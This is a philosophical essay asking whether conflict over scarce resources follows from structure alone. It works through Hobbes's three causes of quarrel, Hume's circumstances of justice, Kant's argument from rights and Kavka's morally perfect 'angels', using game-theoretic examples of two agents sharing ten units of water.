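# Does conflict over scarce resources follow from structure alone, without assumptions about psychology?

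## What counts as structure, as psychology and as conflict

Political philosophers use the phrase *state of nature* for a condition in which no authority can enforce rules or agreements. Scholars of international relations call the same condition *anarchy*. Many writers have argued that agents who share scarce resources under anarchy will end up fighting over them. The classic version, from the seventeenth century, is about people. Later writers applied the reasoning to states, animals and, most recently, artificial agents. Many of these writers aim to derive the fighting from the circumstances alone, whatever the agents are like.

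The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that two men who desire the same thing, and cannot both enjoy it, "become enemies" and try to destroy or subdue one another. He listed three causes of quarrel (competition, distrust and glory), and glory at least looks like a fact about people. Many readers have thought that the argument works without it. In the 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, Don Ross retold the parties' reasoning as a logic "derived from their situations", which doesn't require either party to be immoral, only that each thinks the other might cheat.

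### The argument and its possible conclusions

Stripped down, the argument has four premises:

1. There are several agents.
2. Their goals compete.
3. They draw on a finite stock of a rival resource, meaning one where one agent's use takes away from another's, and the stock is smaller than what they would use between them.
4. No authority can enforce rules or agreements among them.

The conclusion is that the agents will end up in mutual conflict. "Conflict" could mean at least four things here, and some are much harder to prove than others.

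The weakest kind of conflict is a *conflict of interest*, in which no available outcome is best for every agent. Two travellers who both want the last seat on a train have a conflict of interest even if neither has noticed the other. In *Theories of Conflict*, the peace researcher Johan Galtung defined conflict slightly more narrowly, as actors in pursuit of incompatible goals. The actors must be acting on their goals, though they need not be fighting.

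*Competition* is striving for the same thing without acting against the rival. The sociologists Bartos and Wehr, in *Understanding Conflict*, give the example of several businesspeople who bid for one contract. While they merely bid, they compete. Once one of them spreads false rumours about another or makes threats, they are in conflict as Bartos and Wehr use the word. (They concede that some writers treat competition as a special kind of conflict.)

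*Fighting* is action an agent takes, at some loss to itself, to take from, disable or destroy another agent. Most people understand "conflict" to mean fighting, and fighting is what makes the argument alarming.

The remaining candidate for a definition of conflict is what Hobbes called *war*, which is a known readiness to fight, whether or not anyone is fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. His example was kings, who kept forts, garrisons and spies along each other's frontiers even in years without a battle.

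A conflict can be *latent*, with no overt fighting, and Bartos and Wehr point out that a wrestling match is an overt fight with no conflict behind it. A sharper clash of interests also does not necessarily lead to more aggressive behaviour. *Conflict, interest and strategy*, a game-theoretic paper, distinguishes how incompatible the actors' preferences are, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had proposed to measure, from how inclined the actors are to conciliate or to challenge. On its account, a theory of conflict needs both. An argument that infers war from incompatible preferences alone leaves out the actors' inclinations, which are harder to establish.

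### Two agents and ten units of water

Suppose two agents, A and B, find 10 units of water in a dry place. Each could use all of it. Whatever one drinks is gone for the other, and nobody is there to keep order, so all four premises hold.

A conflict of interest follows immediately, because A and B would each do best with all 10 units and no division gives both of them that. The deduction requires scarcity, since a stock of 20 units would be enough for both, and rivalry, since both could read the resource if it were a weather forecast. Anarchy, the absence of enforcement, affects only what A and B do about the conflict. Their interests would clash even with a police officer standing next to the water.

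The premises do not determine what A and B will do. They may fight, they may take 5 units each, or B may yield, perhaps because B is weaker, knows of another well, or does not care enough about the water to risk an injury. *Conflict*, an encyclopedia article by Murray, North and colleagues, describes the same options for two states that both claim an island: one can withdraw its claim, they can divide the island, or they can fight for it. Withdrawal requires no agreement, so the lack of an enforcer does not prevent it. Anarchy means that nobody can force B to respect an equal division, but it does not follow that B will break it.

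Parties with a conflict of interest can also share interests. Bartos and Wehr illustrate this with invented numbers for a factory. The workers value a wage of $20 an hour at 7 points and a wage of $10 at −4, while the managers value the same wages at −3 and 8. Their wage goals are incompatible, since each has positive value for only one side. But both sides want the firm to stay solvent, which is worth 2 points to the workers and 5 to the managers. They can also both accept a wage of $15, which is worth 1.5 points to the workers and 2.5 to the managers if value changes evenly with the wage. A deal that benefits both sides is impossible only in a *zero-sum* conflict, where one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Dividing the water is zero-sum as long as none is wasted, but if a fight can waste water, both agents can lose at the same time.

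So the premises alone imply a conflict of interest but no action. To conclude that the parties will fight, or stay ready to fight, requires at least one more assumption.

### Where the extra premises can go

An added premise can concern the environment, the agents' information, their preferences or their reasoning.

- *Environment*: how much water there is, whether an agent can carry it off, how strong A and B are, how much a fight would spill, whether the one who attacks first has an advantage, who can watch whom. These are the *structural* assumptions.
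- *Information*: what each agent knows or believes about the stock, about the other's choice, and about what the other wants.
- *Preferences*: how each agent ranks the possible results.
- *Reasoning*: how an agent gets from its preferences and beliefs to a choice. It might calculate, follow a fixed rule or learn by trial and error, and it might or might not expect the other agent to calculate too.

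The line between environment and information is a little awkward to draw. The terrain determines whether a ridge hides B's camp from A, but what A thinks is happening behind the ridge is a fact about A.

People who deny that their argument rests on psychology also often mean different things by "psychology". In the *narrow* sense, a psychological assumption concerns emotions, biases or specifically human motives such as pride. Bartos and Wehr, for example, hold that conflict can start from either incompatible goals or hostility, which they treat as an emotion that makes people lash out without weighing the consequences. An argument free of psychology in the narrow sense has to derive conflict from the incompatible goals alone.

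In the *broad* sense, a psychological assumption is one about anything that determines how an agent chooses, including its goals and its decision rule. "A wants as much water as it can get" counts because it is an assumption about A rather than the water, even though it attributes no human motive to A and could be true of a plant or an irrigation controller. By this standard, the premise of competing goals is already psychological, and the useful question is how much more the argument has to assume about the agents.

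Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is divided in a similar way. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, Ross contrasts *behavioural* game theory, which builds in experimental findings about how people frame choices and feel about unequal shares, with what Ross calls "non-psychological" game theory. The latter defines an agent's *utility* as whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, a definition that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938 and makes no claim about feelings or inner states. Theorists like this definition because it lets them apply the mathematics to "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country". The theory still assigns a utility function to the bee, so it is non-psychological only in the narrow sense.

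### The same water, different games

We can see how much preferences matter by giving A and B a specific choice. One agent uses 2.5 units of water a day, so the stock would last one agent four days. Each agent chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back and take only half the stock or to grab. If both hold back, each gets two days' water. If one grabs and the other holds back, the grabber gets three days' water, the other gets none, and one day's water spills into the sand. If both grab, they spill half the stock and get one day's water each. The table lists A's amount first.

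| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A grabs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Unravelling into war*, a paper on Hobbes, Schaefer and Sohn (2021) use these same numbers as dollar amounts. They insist that such a table is only a *game form*, which consists of the available actions and their material results. A *game* also includes each player's preferences over those results, which theorists write as *payoffs*, with a higher number for a result that the player ranks higher. The numbers in a true prisoner's dilemma, as Hausman (2015) presents it in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, are positions in each player's preference ranking, not amounts of money or water.

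Suppose first that each agent cares only about its own amount, so the payoffs match the days of water. If B holds back, A gets 3 by grabbing and 2 by holding back. If B grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by holding back. Grabbing is better either way, which makes it a *dominant* choice, and B is in the same position. The result (1,1) is also the only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In every other outcome, an agent that holds back would gain by grabbing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents grab and end up with one day's water each when they could have had two.

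Talking beforehand does not resolve the dilemma for A and B. A promise to hold back means little because each does better by breaking it and nobody can enforce it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for the original story of two prisoners. Taking turns also fails, because B will grab even after seeing A hold back. This is where the argument first depends on the premise that there is no enforcement.

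Suppose the water, the spillage and the available actions stay the same, but both agents dislike gaining at another's expense. Each would rather have two days' water while the other has two than three while the other has none. Each still prefers one day's water apiece to being the one who goes without. An agent now does best by matching the other's choice, so neither choice is dominant and there are two equilibria, (2,2) if both hold back and (1,1) if both grab. Schaefer and Sohn quantify a dislike of inequality and find that mutual restraint is an equilibrium when the dislike is strong enough in both agents and both know it. Peace is still not guaranteed, because two such agents will both grab if each expects the other to. The outcome now depends on what they expect of each other, which made no difference in the selfish version.

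If each player cared only about how much the *other* gets, holding back would be dominant and the outcome would always be (2,2). The same game form has thus produced guaranteed grabbing, guaranteed restraint and something in between, depending on what the players care about.

Schaefer and Sohn object that most models of Hobbes's state of nature assume, without justification, that material results and preferences coincide. Their objection bears on a well-known defence of the structural view by Ross, who argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "the logic of the prisoners' situation, not their psychology" traps the players in a prisoner's dilemma. He supports this with an example of two saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and another who wants to feed the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give the most if both name the same city, less if each names the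 other's city, and least if each names her own. Each saint does better for her own children by naming her own city, whatever the other does, so both do, and the agency gives the least. The saints therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even though neither is selfish.

The story shows that the dilemma does not require selfishness or any other psychology in the narrow sense. But the "situation" in Ross's phrase includes the payoffs, which reflect everything a player cares about. Ross grants that prisoners who cared enough about each other would be playing a different game. It is nearly true by definition that agents in a prisoner's dilemma will grab. The argument from scarcity also needs the claim that agents who are short of water, with no police, are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the table of days' water cannot establish that.

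The two games also require different amounts of reasoning. When grabbing is dominant, an agent only has to choose what it prefers and needs no beliefs about the other agent. It need not even deliberate, since natural selection could have given it a disposition to grab. When there are two equilibria, A has a reason to play its part in one of them only if it expects B to play its part in the same one.

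### Why the question matters

A derivation of conflict that depends on pride covers only proud agents. If it used only resources, relative power and the lack of an enforcer, it would cover anything that acts, including people, firms, states, microbes and machines. Hobbes already extended his argument from individuals to kings. Writers who discuss only humans also want to assume less about them. Schaefer and Sohn cite the philosopher Hun Chung, who set out in 2015 to explain universal conflict in the state of nature without assuming that everyone is an egoist.

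The answer also affects the remedy. If fighting comes from the agents' character, better agents would fight less, so it makes sense to educate people or build agents carefully. If it comes from the structure, good character will not be enough. Ross takes the structural view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advising agents who want to avoid bad outcomes to prevent certain games from arising rather than count on becoming different agents once they are in one. Hobbes's remedy, a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, is a structural change of this kind.

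Each assumption about what the agents want or how they reason makes the conclusion easier to prove but narrows the set of agents it applies to. For example, a proof for agents who care only about their own water does not cover two agents who would rather have two days' supply each than have one get three days' supply and the other none.

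## Hobbes's own argument, 1642 to 1651

Hobbes first published the argument in *De Cive*, which came out in Latin in 1642 and in English in 1651, and then again in *Leviathan*. He wanted to show that people need a sovereign with absolute power. As Piirimäe points out in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2006), Hobbes could not portray people as war-loving or madly irrational, because the same people have to be sensible enough to set up a sovereign and obey it. So he had to explain how people who prefer peace end up at war.

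### The version in *De Cive*

In *De Cive*, Hobbes starts from mutual fear and gives it two causes. The first is equality, since human bodies break so easily that the weakest man can kill the strongest, and so nobody can rely on his own strength. The second is that everyone has some will to hurt others, though for different reasons. A vainglorious man thinks himself above others and demands respect and the freedom to do as he likes. A temperate man allows others whatever he allows himself, and is willing to hurt only because he has to defend himself and his goods against the vainglorious man.

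Hobbes turns to scarcity two paragraphs later. He writes that the most common reason men want to hurt each other is that many of them want the same thing at once and very often can neither use it in common nor divide it. The strongest must then have it, and only the sword can settle who is strongest.

Hobbes's argument assumes more than a shortage. The agents must want something they can't share by dividing it, such as a cow they both want to milk, rather than ten units of water. They could still draw lots or take turns, as Hobbes himself recommends for indivisible things in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, but nobody can make the loser respect the draw. It also has to be unclear who would win a fight, which equality ensures, because a man who could see that he was going to lose might give way.

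Some critics objected that frightened people would run away from each other rather than found societies. Hobbes answered that by fear he meant "a certain foresight of future evil", not fright, and that a man who locks his door or carries a sword on a journey is afraid in this sense. An agent with no emotions could also be afraid in this sense if it could predict harm and preferred to avoid it.

Hobbes also did not need to assume that most people are dangerous. In the preface he replies to readers who thought he was calling all men wicked. Even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, he says, we cannot tell them apart, so the most honest people still have to suspect others and act first. This assumption about information means that a small number of wicked people can be enough to make everyone else suspicious and ready to act first.

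*De Cive* is inconsistent about vanity, however. Hobbes calls the desire for the same thing the most frequent cause of harm, but in summing up six paragraphs later, he traces men's inclination to hurt each other "chiefly" to their vain esteem of themselves. Readers can therefore quote the same chapter to show that his argument depends on pride or that it depends on scarcity.

### Why nobody can stop at enough power

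In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only with death. He explains this desire mostly by insecurity rather than greed. Even a man who does not hope for more pleasure than he has already had, and who might be content with moderate power, cannot make sure of what he has now without getting more.

Part of the reason, on Hobbes's account, is that people plan ahead and want to make sure they can satisfy their future desires as well as their present ones. Accordingly, he defines *power* in chapter 10 as a man's present means to some future good (quoted in the course notes in Pomona College's *The State of Nature*).

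The rest of the reason is that power is comparative. In *The Elements of Law*, a treatise he finished in 1640, Hobbes argued that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, so that power is "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers cancel out. Suppose A and B each have a well and a spear. If B makes a second spear, A's hold on its well gets weaker, even though A has lost nothing and B may only have wanted to feel safer. If A then makes a second spear, their relative power is the same as at the start, but both have spent labour.

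Piirimäe concludes that competition in *Leviathan* does not come only from a shortage of natural resources. Even if there were enough food for everyone to have an equal share, there could still be too little of whatever gives one person an edge over the rest. This helps the structural reading because it derives scarcity from a concern for safety, without assuming large appetites. But this kind of scarcity arises only if somebody has a reason to fear an attack. If A were certain that B would never want A's well, A would have no reason to worry about B having a second spear.

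Greed also remains a motive in Hobbes's argument. He names insecurity as the cause, but he says only that men are "not always" after more delight, which implies that sometimes they are. Once his kings have secured their power by laws at home and wars abroad, they want fame from new conquests, or ease, or admiration for their skill in some art.

### The order of chapter 13

Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, sets out the argument in order, starting again with equality. The weakest man can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. This is a fact about relative power and how easy killing is, so it belongs to the environment. Hobbes also claims that men are equal in mind, partly for the joking reason that everyone seems satisfied with his own share of wisdom.

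Hobbes derives equality of *hope* from equality of ability. By this he means each man's belief that he has as good a chance as the next of getting what he wants, and this belief stops people from giving up. The Pomona College notes suggest asking what kind of inequality would block the argument. Presumably it would have to be so great that the weaker party saw no point in resisting. In *De Cive*, Hobbes accepts that an irresistible power would rule those who could not resist it.

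*Competition* follows when two men want something that only one of them can have, and they become enemies. The environment makes the thing scarce, but the conflict also depends on motives. Each man must want the thing and not care enough about the other to give it up. Hobbes says they aim mainly at their own preservation and sometimes only at pleasure.

The next step is *diffidence*, Hobbes's word for distrust. Anyone who plants, builds or holds a good piece of land must expect others to come in a group and take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty. The invaders must expect the same from the next group. Hobbes says no protection is "so reasonable, as anticipation", by which he means mastering everyone you can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to threaten you.

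This step works only if attacking is safer than defending, people cannot tell who will attack them, and they think ahead. Hobbes also gives no reason in the paragraph on anticipation why conquest would be more reasonable than a defensive alliance, although he had written in chapter 11 that fear of oppression leads a man either to anticipate or to seek help from others.

He now mentions, for the first time, people who enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Because of them, those who would be happy "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by defence alone. He discusses *glory* last. Every man, he says, wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and where there is no common power he will punish signs of contempt violently enough to get people killed.

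Hobbes then lists the three causes of quarrel and concludes that people without a common power are at war. He defines war as a known readiness to fight, so he doesn't have to show that any particular pair will fight.

A little later Hobbes calls the conclusion an "inference, made from the passions", and in chapter 17 he repeats that war is "necessarily consequent" to men's natural passions when no visible power keeps them in awe. These passages don't settle the matter against the structural reading, because Hobbes uses *passion* much more broadly than we do. At the end of chapter 13 he names three passions that incline men to peace: the fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of getting one by work. Fear and desire can therefore drive people towards war or peace, depending on whether anyone can protect them. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*,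 argues more generally that Hobbes treats human nature as constant, and that the same motives lead to different actions depending on whether the situation promises security.

So Hobbes's phrase rules out an argument with no psychology in the broad sense, but it leaves open whether pride is necessary. He asks readers who distrust the inference to consider that they lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own children and servants, even with laws and armed officers to protect them. Since people lock chests because they are worried about theft rather than insults, this evidence suggests that pride may not be necessary.

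### Egoism, pride or fear

On one long-standing reading, the argument depends on universal egoism, the view that everyone acts only for his own good. Some passages support this reading. In *De Cive* Hobbes says that people form societies less from love of their fellows than from love of themselves. In *The Elements of Law* he explains even charity in terms of power, saying that a man can have no greater proof of his own power than finding that he can satisfy other people's desires as well as his own.

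Hobbes's argument in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* doesn't require everyone to be selfish. Two parents who want the same field for their children become enemies just as two misers would, and Hobbes says that men also fight over slights to their kindred, friends and nation. In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a weaker premise, *predominant egoism*, which holds that self-interest usually, but not always, outweighs concern for others when the two conflict.

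Predominant egoism seems closer to the text. Hobbes writes that men's end is "principally" their own conservation, and a man has good reason to arm himself if a fair number of the people he meets would rob him. Hoekstra likewise takes Hobbes's premises to be generally rather than universally true. But predominant egoism is still a claim about motives, so a structural reading cannot simply assume it.

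Other readers attribute the conflict to passions that overpower reason. They rely on chapter 14, where Hobbes says that the bonds of words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger unless people fear some coercive power. According to Piirimäe, the philosophers David Gauthier and Jean Hampton both set out accounts of this kind, in which peace would be rational but too many people are not rational enough to keep their agreements. Hampton found the account inadequate because it would take an implausibly high proportion of passionate people to produce that much war, and such people might never manage to institute a sovereign.

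Hampton's worry about numbers looks weaker in light of the preface to *De Cive*, where a few wicked people are enough if nobody can identify them. The order of chapter 13 is a bigger problem for this reading, because Hobbes argues for anticipation there before he mentions agreements. He also calls anticipation reasonable rather than presenting it as a lapse.

Piirimäe's own reading gives the main role to glory. In chapter 15 Hobbes argues that only a fool would break an agreement after the other side has kept it. Piirimäe infers from this that a rational man prefers mutual peace to a successful attack. On this reading, peace fails because people care about doing better than others as well as about doing well. Using two sets of invented payoffs, Piirimäe calculates that attacking a peaceful neighbour becomes worthwhile once relative standing makes up more than a third of what a man cares about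 in the first set, or more than a seventh in the second. Without glory, timid people might also submit to bold ones, and a stable pecking order could limit the fighting, but Hobbes's men refuse to accept open inferiority.

The calculation shows that pride can turn a peaceful situation into a violent one, but not that Hobbes needed it to. His paragraph on glory comes after the case for anticipation and begins with "Again", which suggests that glory is an additional reason. He says that modest people cannot just stand on their defence because they would not survive, not because they would be ashamed. Piirimäe even gives a reason unrelated to honour for preferring war to submission, which is that a master may force you into worse dangers than you would have faced alone.

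Abizadeh's *Hobbes on the Causes of War* (2011) gives scarcity an even smaller role, arguing that Hobbesian war comes mainly from disagreement, because people are touchy and read disagreement as contempt. *De Cive* supports this quite well. Hobbes says there that the fiercest wars are those between sects of the same religion or factions of the same state. Scarcity sounds like an afterthought in the dedication, where he predicts that if people understood human actions as well as they understand geometry, they would have hardly any pretence left for war, unless the earth grew too small for its inhabitants.

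In *Leviathan*, however, "a different opinion" appears only in a list of trifles that men fight over for reputation, alongside a word and a smile. Abizadeh's later paper, *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, accepts that the argument changed. It holds that by *Leviathan* Hobbes had given up the claim that war is rooted mainly in vainglorious individuals who want to dominate, and that the argument from glory he kept descends from an older one about comparison.

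Schaefer and Sohn rely on the order of exposition. They argue that Hobbes has already derived war from competition and distrust before any lover of conquest appears, so such people make matters worse but are not necessary. Hobbes introduces them with the word "Also", which fits. (He only declares that there is war after he has discussed glory, so the text is not quite as tidy as Schaefer and Sohn suggest.)

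Schaefer and Sohn's reading is less structural than it might seem. They keep glory as a motive, since they think even modest people will risk their lives to answer an insult. Some people in the war also want more than to be left alone. The farmer in chapter 13 fears a raid because other people want his crop. The Pomona College notes argue, convincingly, that distrust presupposes competition, because people with nothing to gain from fighting give each other little reason to strike first. Some people must prefer taking from others to leaving them alone, or others must at least suspect that they do.

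Schaefer and Sohn's reading fits the sequence of chapter 13 best, but Hoekstra is probably right that Hobbes was not trying to derive war from the fewest possible assumptions. Earlier writers had described man as basically competitive, or timid, or proud, and Hobbes could tell each of them that war would follow on their own view. War would come even sooner in a mixed population, because the timid would have more to fear. Using three motives makes the conclusion harder to escape, but it also obscures which of them the conclusion needs.

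### Rousseau's objection

In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), often called the Second Discourse, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that Hobbes had attributed to natural man passions that only society produces. Montesquieu had made a similar complaint a few years earlier. As Hoekstra explains, the crucial case is glory. A man who has always lived alone has had nobody to admire or despise him, so it is hard to see how he could have come to care about glory.

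Hoekstra replies that Hobbes's natural condition includes society. The condition exists wherever there is no sovereign, including in a civil war, and it contains families, raiding parties and defensive groups, so people live among others and can become vain. Hobbes does write that there is "no society" there, but Hoekstra considers this the most extreme sentence in the description and finds many indications to the contrary. The reply is a good defence of Hobbes's politics, since his readers might fall back into civil war. It is less useful for an argument about agents in general, because it allows that one of the three causes may depend on a history of living with others.

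The best Hobbesian reply is that people can compete and fear each other without being vain. Two solitary strangers who have never heard of honour can both want the last fruit on a tree, and each can work out that the other might kill for it.

Rousseau also answered this by arguing that natural man has few wants and hardly thinks beyond the present day, so he would look for fruit elsewhere and would not plan a first strike. The objection is serious because fear in Hobbes's sense is foresight, and not every creature has much of it. But Rousseau's peace depends on there being other trees and on nobody thinking ahead. If there are no other trees and the two strangers have foresight, they have a reason to fight again, even if neither is vain.

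### What is left without glory

Some of what Hobbes calls glory is a kind of caution. In chapter 10 he writes that "reputation of power, is power", because people who need protection will join a man they believe to be strong. Potential attackers also tend to leave him alone. A man may therefore avenge an insult to deter others from taking his crops. Piirimäe and the Pomona College notes both explain much of the concern with reputation this way. This part of the concern serves safety, so it would remain if we removed glory from the argument.

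The rest is pleasure in being above other people. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes compares life to a race with no goal or prize except being foremost, in which happiness is continually overtaking the next runner. People without this pleasure wouldn't fight over a smile when nothing else was at stake. They would also have one less reason to fight in the midst of plenty, since superiority is scarce even when food is abundant. As Hobbes notes in *De Cive*, if everyone has glory, nobody does. These people would fight only if there were a real shortage of something, or if they suspected that somebody would attack anyway.

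Submission also becomes easier to accept, as Piirimäe's argument about pecking orders implies. But Hobbes has an answer in *De Cive* that doesn't involve pride. He says victory cannot end the war, because men are so equal that even a conqueror is in constant danger and would be lucky to die of old age.

This leaves a war of competition and distrust. The reduced argument assumes an environment in which agents need rival goods that are in short supply, nobody can enforce an agreement, any agent can kill any other, and attacking is safer than waiting. It also assumes that agents cannot reliably tell who will attack. They must want to survive and keep what they will need later, and at least some of them must be willing to take from others, or be suspected of it. They must also look ahead and expect others to do the same. None of this is psychology in the narrow sense, but an agent that did not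 care about its own future, or never thought about it, would have no reason to attack first.

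## Hume, Kant and Kavka on agents of good will

Even without glory as a motive, Hobbes's war arises only if someone will or might take what another person wants to keep. People of good will therefore seem safe from it, unless scarcity can bring them into conflict too.

### Hume's conditions for a quarrel

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume traced quarrels over possessions to people's "selfishness and limited generosity" in circumstances where goods are scarce and pass easily from one person to another. Nobody can take away our peace of mind, and someone who injures our bodies gains nothing by it, but a thief can carry off our possessions and get as much use out of them as we did.

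The American philosopher John Rawls later named such conditions the *circumstances of justice*, since Hume thought people invent rules of justice and property to deal with the quarrels. Hume returned to the subject in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), where he takes the conditions away one at a time. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to call an object "mine" when he could reach out for another just as good. We already treat air this way. Hume adds that in some countries people may own water but not land, because water is scarce there. He then restores the scarcity and imagines that everyone cares as much about others' interests as about his own. Neighbours would then have no reason to mark the boundary between their fields.

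So for Hume scarcity is not enough. The quarrel also needs a fact about motives, and no argument from resources alone can supply it.

Hume describes the normal human situation as one of moderate scarcity, but only his theory of justice requires that scarcity not be extreme, since people quarrel over resources in either case. After a shipwreck or in a starving city, he says, people may seize whatever will keep them alive, and the rules of property lapse. He also assumes that people are roughly equal in power. If a species of rational creatures were too weak to resist us, they would have to hand over whatever we coveted, and we would not need to fight them for it.

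Hume has in mind a motive broader than selfishness. He thinks that most people's kind affections, taken together, outweigh their selfish ones, and he points out that heads of families spend most of their money on their wives and children. But we care most about those close to us, and he considers this partial generosity almost as bad for a large society as narrow selfishness.

Hume also denied that these conditions lead to lasting war. People soon notice that they gain more by leaving each other's goods alone if others do the same, and a convention forms without any promise, much as two men in a boat learn to row together. He therefore called the state of nature a fiction. He admitted that people see this interest less clearly once a society grows large.

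In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls restates the circumstances of justice and assumes even less about motives. He describes people of roughly similar powers who live close together under moderate scarcity, have different plans of life and fallible judgement, and make conflicting claims. Their plans need not be selfish. In *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* (2016), Estlund likewise drops Hume's focus on property and writes of conflicts between people's aims and convictions.

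### Ten units of water for two good causes

Suppose A runs a clinic and wants all 10 units of water for the patients. B runs a plant nursery that will feed a village next year, and wants all 10 units for the seedlings. Neither will drink any of it, but no division is best for both. If A and B each care only about their own cause, they can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, like Ross's two saints. For goals to compete, the agents only have to care about different things, or about the same things to different degrees.

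Making the agents more generous does not necessarily make their preferences compatible. If A wanted only B to have the water, and B wanted only A to have it, they would still disagree about the best division, though it is hard to imagine them fighting over it.

The conflict of interest disappears if both agents rank the outcomes the same way. Suppose that A and B both want to save as many lives as possible, no matter whose. They agree that the clinic will save three lives with each of its first six units of water and one life with each unit after that, while the nursery will save two lives with every unit. Giving six units to the clinic and four to the nursery saves 26 lives. Giving all ten to the clinic saves 22, and giving all ten to the nursery saves 20. Both agents therefore want the six–four split. Water is as scarce as before, and nobody enforces the split, but A and B have nothing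 to fight about. Rawls made the same point about an association of saints who all accept one clearly defined ideal.

The agents also need to have the same beliefs. Suppose B thinks that the clinic's patients are so ill that a unit of water there will save only one life. B will then want all 10 units for the nursery. Strictly speaking, their interests still do not conflict, because both want whichever division actually saves the most lives. But each now has a reason to stop the other. They may agree if they can compare evidence. Evidence won't help if they disagree about values, such as whether saving someone this week matters more than saving someone next year.

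### Kant's argument from the idea of a right

In section 44 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Immanuel Kant argues that people in a state of nature, where there is no public law, cannot be secure against violence from one another, however well disposed they are. This is because each has the right to do what seems right and good to him without depending on anyone else's opinion. Kant says we don't need experience of human violence to know that they are insecure.

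Kant relies more on motives in section 42, where he writes that people need not wait for bitter experience of others, since they can see in themselves the general human inclination to lord it over other people. The argument in section 44 does not depend on that inclination.

Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains that Kant's argument is *a priori* because it relies only on what having a right to a thing involves, not on experience. Hobbes and Locke pointed to human weaknesses such as partiality and limited knowledge, but the problems Kant identifies remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be".

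Suppose A fills a jar from the pool and claims it. While A is holding the jar, B cannot take it without interfering with A's person. But A also wants B to leave the jar alone when A is asleep or away, which would put B under a new obligation. Ripstein asks how A alone could create that obligation when neither has authority over the other. Kant answers that A can bind B only by using a power that everyone has authorised, and a state of nature has no institution to confer such a power. A also has no standing to enforce the claim in everyone's name. And if they disagree about where A's share ends, each has only a private judgement, and neither has to defer to the other's.

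In *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an English translation of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant applies the point about judges even to a sovereign. He says the sovereign should hold no private estates, since there would be no independent judge to settle disputes with subjects over them.

The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that people often impose obligations on others by their own acts. Someone who starts playing on a free public tennis court obliges everyone else to keep off it, and someone who registers an invention stops others from copying it. Simmons also mentions buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein replies that public courts and patent offices depend on public authority, and that the stamp's buyer creates no new obligation, because the others had no right to take the stamp from its previous owner either. This answers the examples but won't persuade someone who believes,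 with Locke, that A's work in filling the jar is enough to make it A's. Even a Lockean, however, has to say who decides when A and B disagree about what the work covered.

Kant's conclusion is about what people are entitled to, not what they will do. He says that a state of nature need not be a state of injustice, in which people deal with each other only by force. Such a state lacks justice because nobody is competent to give a binding verdict when people dispute their rights. Two neighbours could live in it for fifty years without violence, and this would not weaken Kant's argument. Their condition would not even be war in Hobbes's sense if neither was known to be ready to fight.

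The philosopher Anne Margaret Baxley follows Kant in arguing that even morally autonomous "Kantian angels" need a state to guarantee their external freedom. This gives good people a reason to set up a state, but it doesn't follow that they would fight without one. To fight, they would also have to disagree about something in practice and be willing to use force based on their own judgement.

### Kavka's angels

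*Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (Kavka 1995) comes closer to a prediction. Kavka was answering James Madison's remark in *The Federalist* that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Kavka's angels are morally perfect but have ordinary human minds, and they can come into conflict in several ways.

- *Facts.* Angels have limited knowledge, so they can weigh evidence honestly and still reach different conclusions. Kavka refers to what Rawls called the *burdens of judgement*, the obstacles that keep reasonable people from agreeing, such as complicated evidence and differences in experience.
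- *Scope, meaning and application of principles.* A and B may both want to help the neediest but disagree about whether that means the patients or the villagers. They may also disagree about whether the principle covers people not yet born, or about what a moral term means. Hume gives a good example of a principle that settles nothing, which is to give the most property to the most virtuous. Merit is hard to see, and everyone overrates his own.
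- *Ranking of values.* Kavka accepts moral pluralism and denies that there is a single model of angelic behaviour. One angel may put relief of suffering first while another puts keeping faith with the village first.
- *Motivated beliefs.* A belief can fit all the evidence a person has and still be biased, if the person's wishes affected which evidence they looked for.
- *Personal interests.* In the summary of Kavka's argument given in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, morally flawless people can also have legitimate conflicts of interest.

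Motivated belief is psychology in the narrow sense, so a structural argument would have to leave it out. This omission barely weakens Kavka's argument, because limited knowledge and differences over values are enough to make A and B disagree, and artificial or alien agents could have both.

Some of Kavka's angels compromise, as one would expect of good people. He compares the most peaceable ones to Caspar Milquetoast, a comic-strip character who will give way on anything to avoid a quarrel. But angels who think something more important than agreement is at stake may settle only on their own terms. Adapting an argument from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Kavka claims that these *uncompromisers* would spread.

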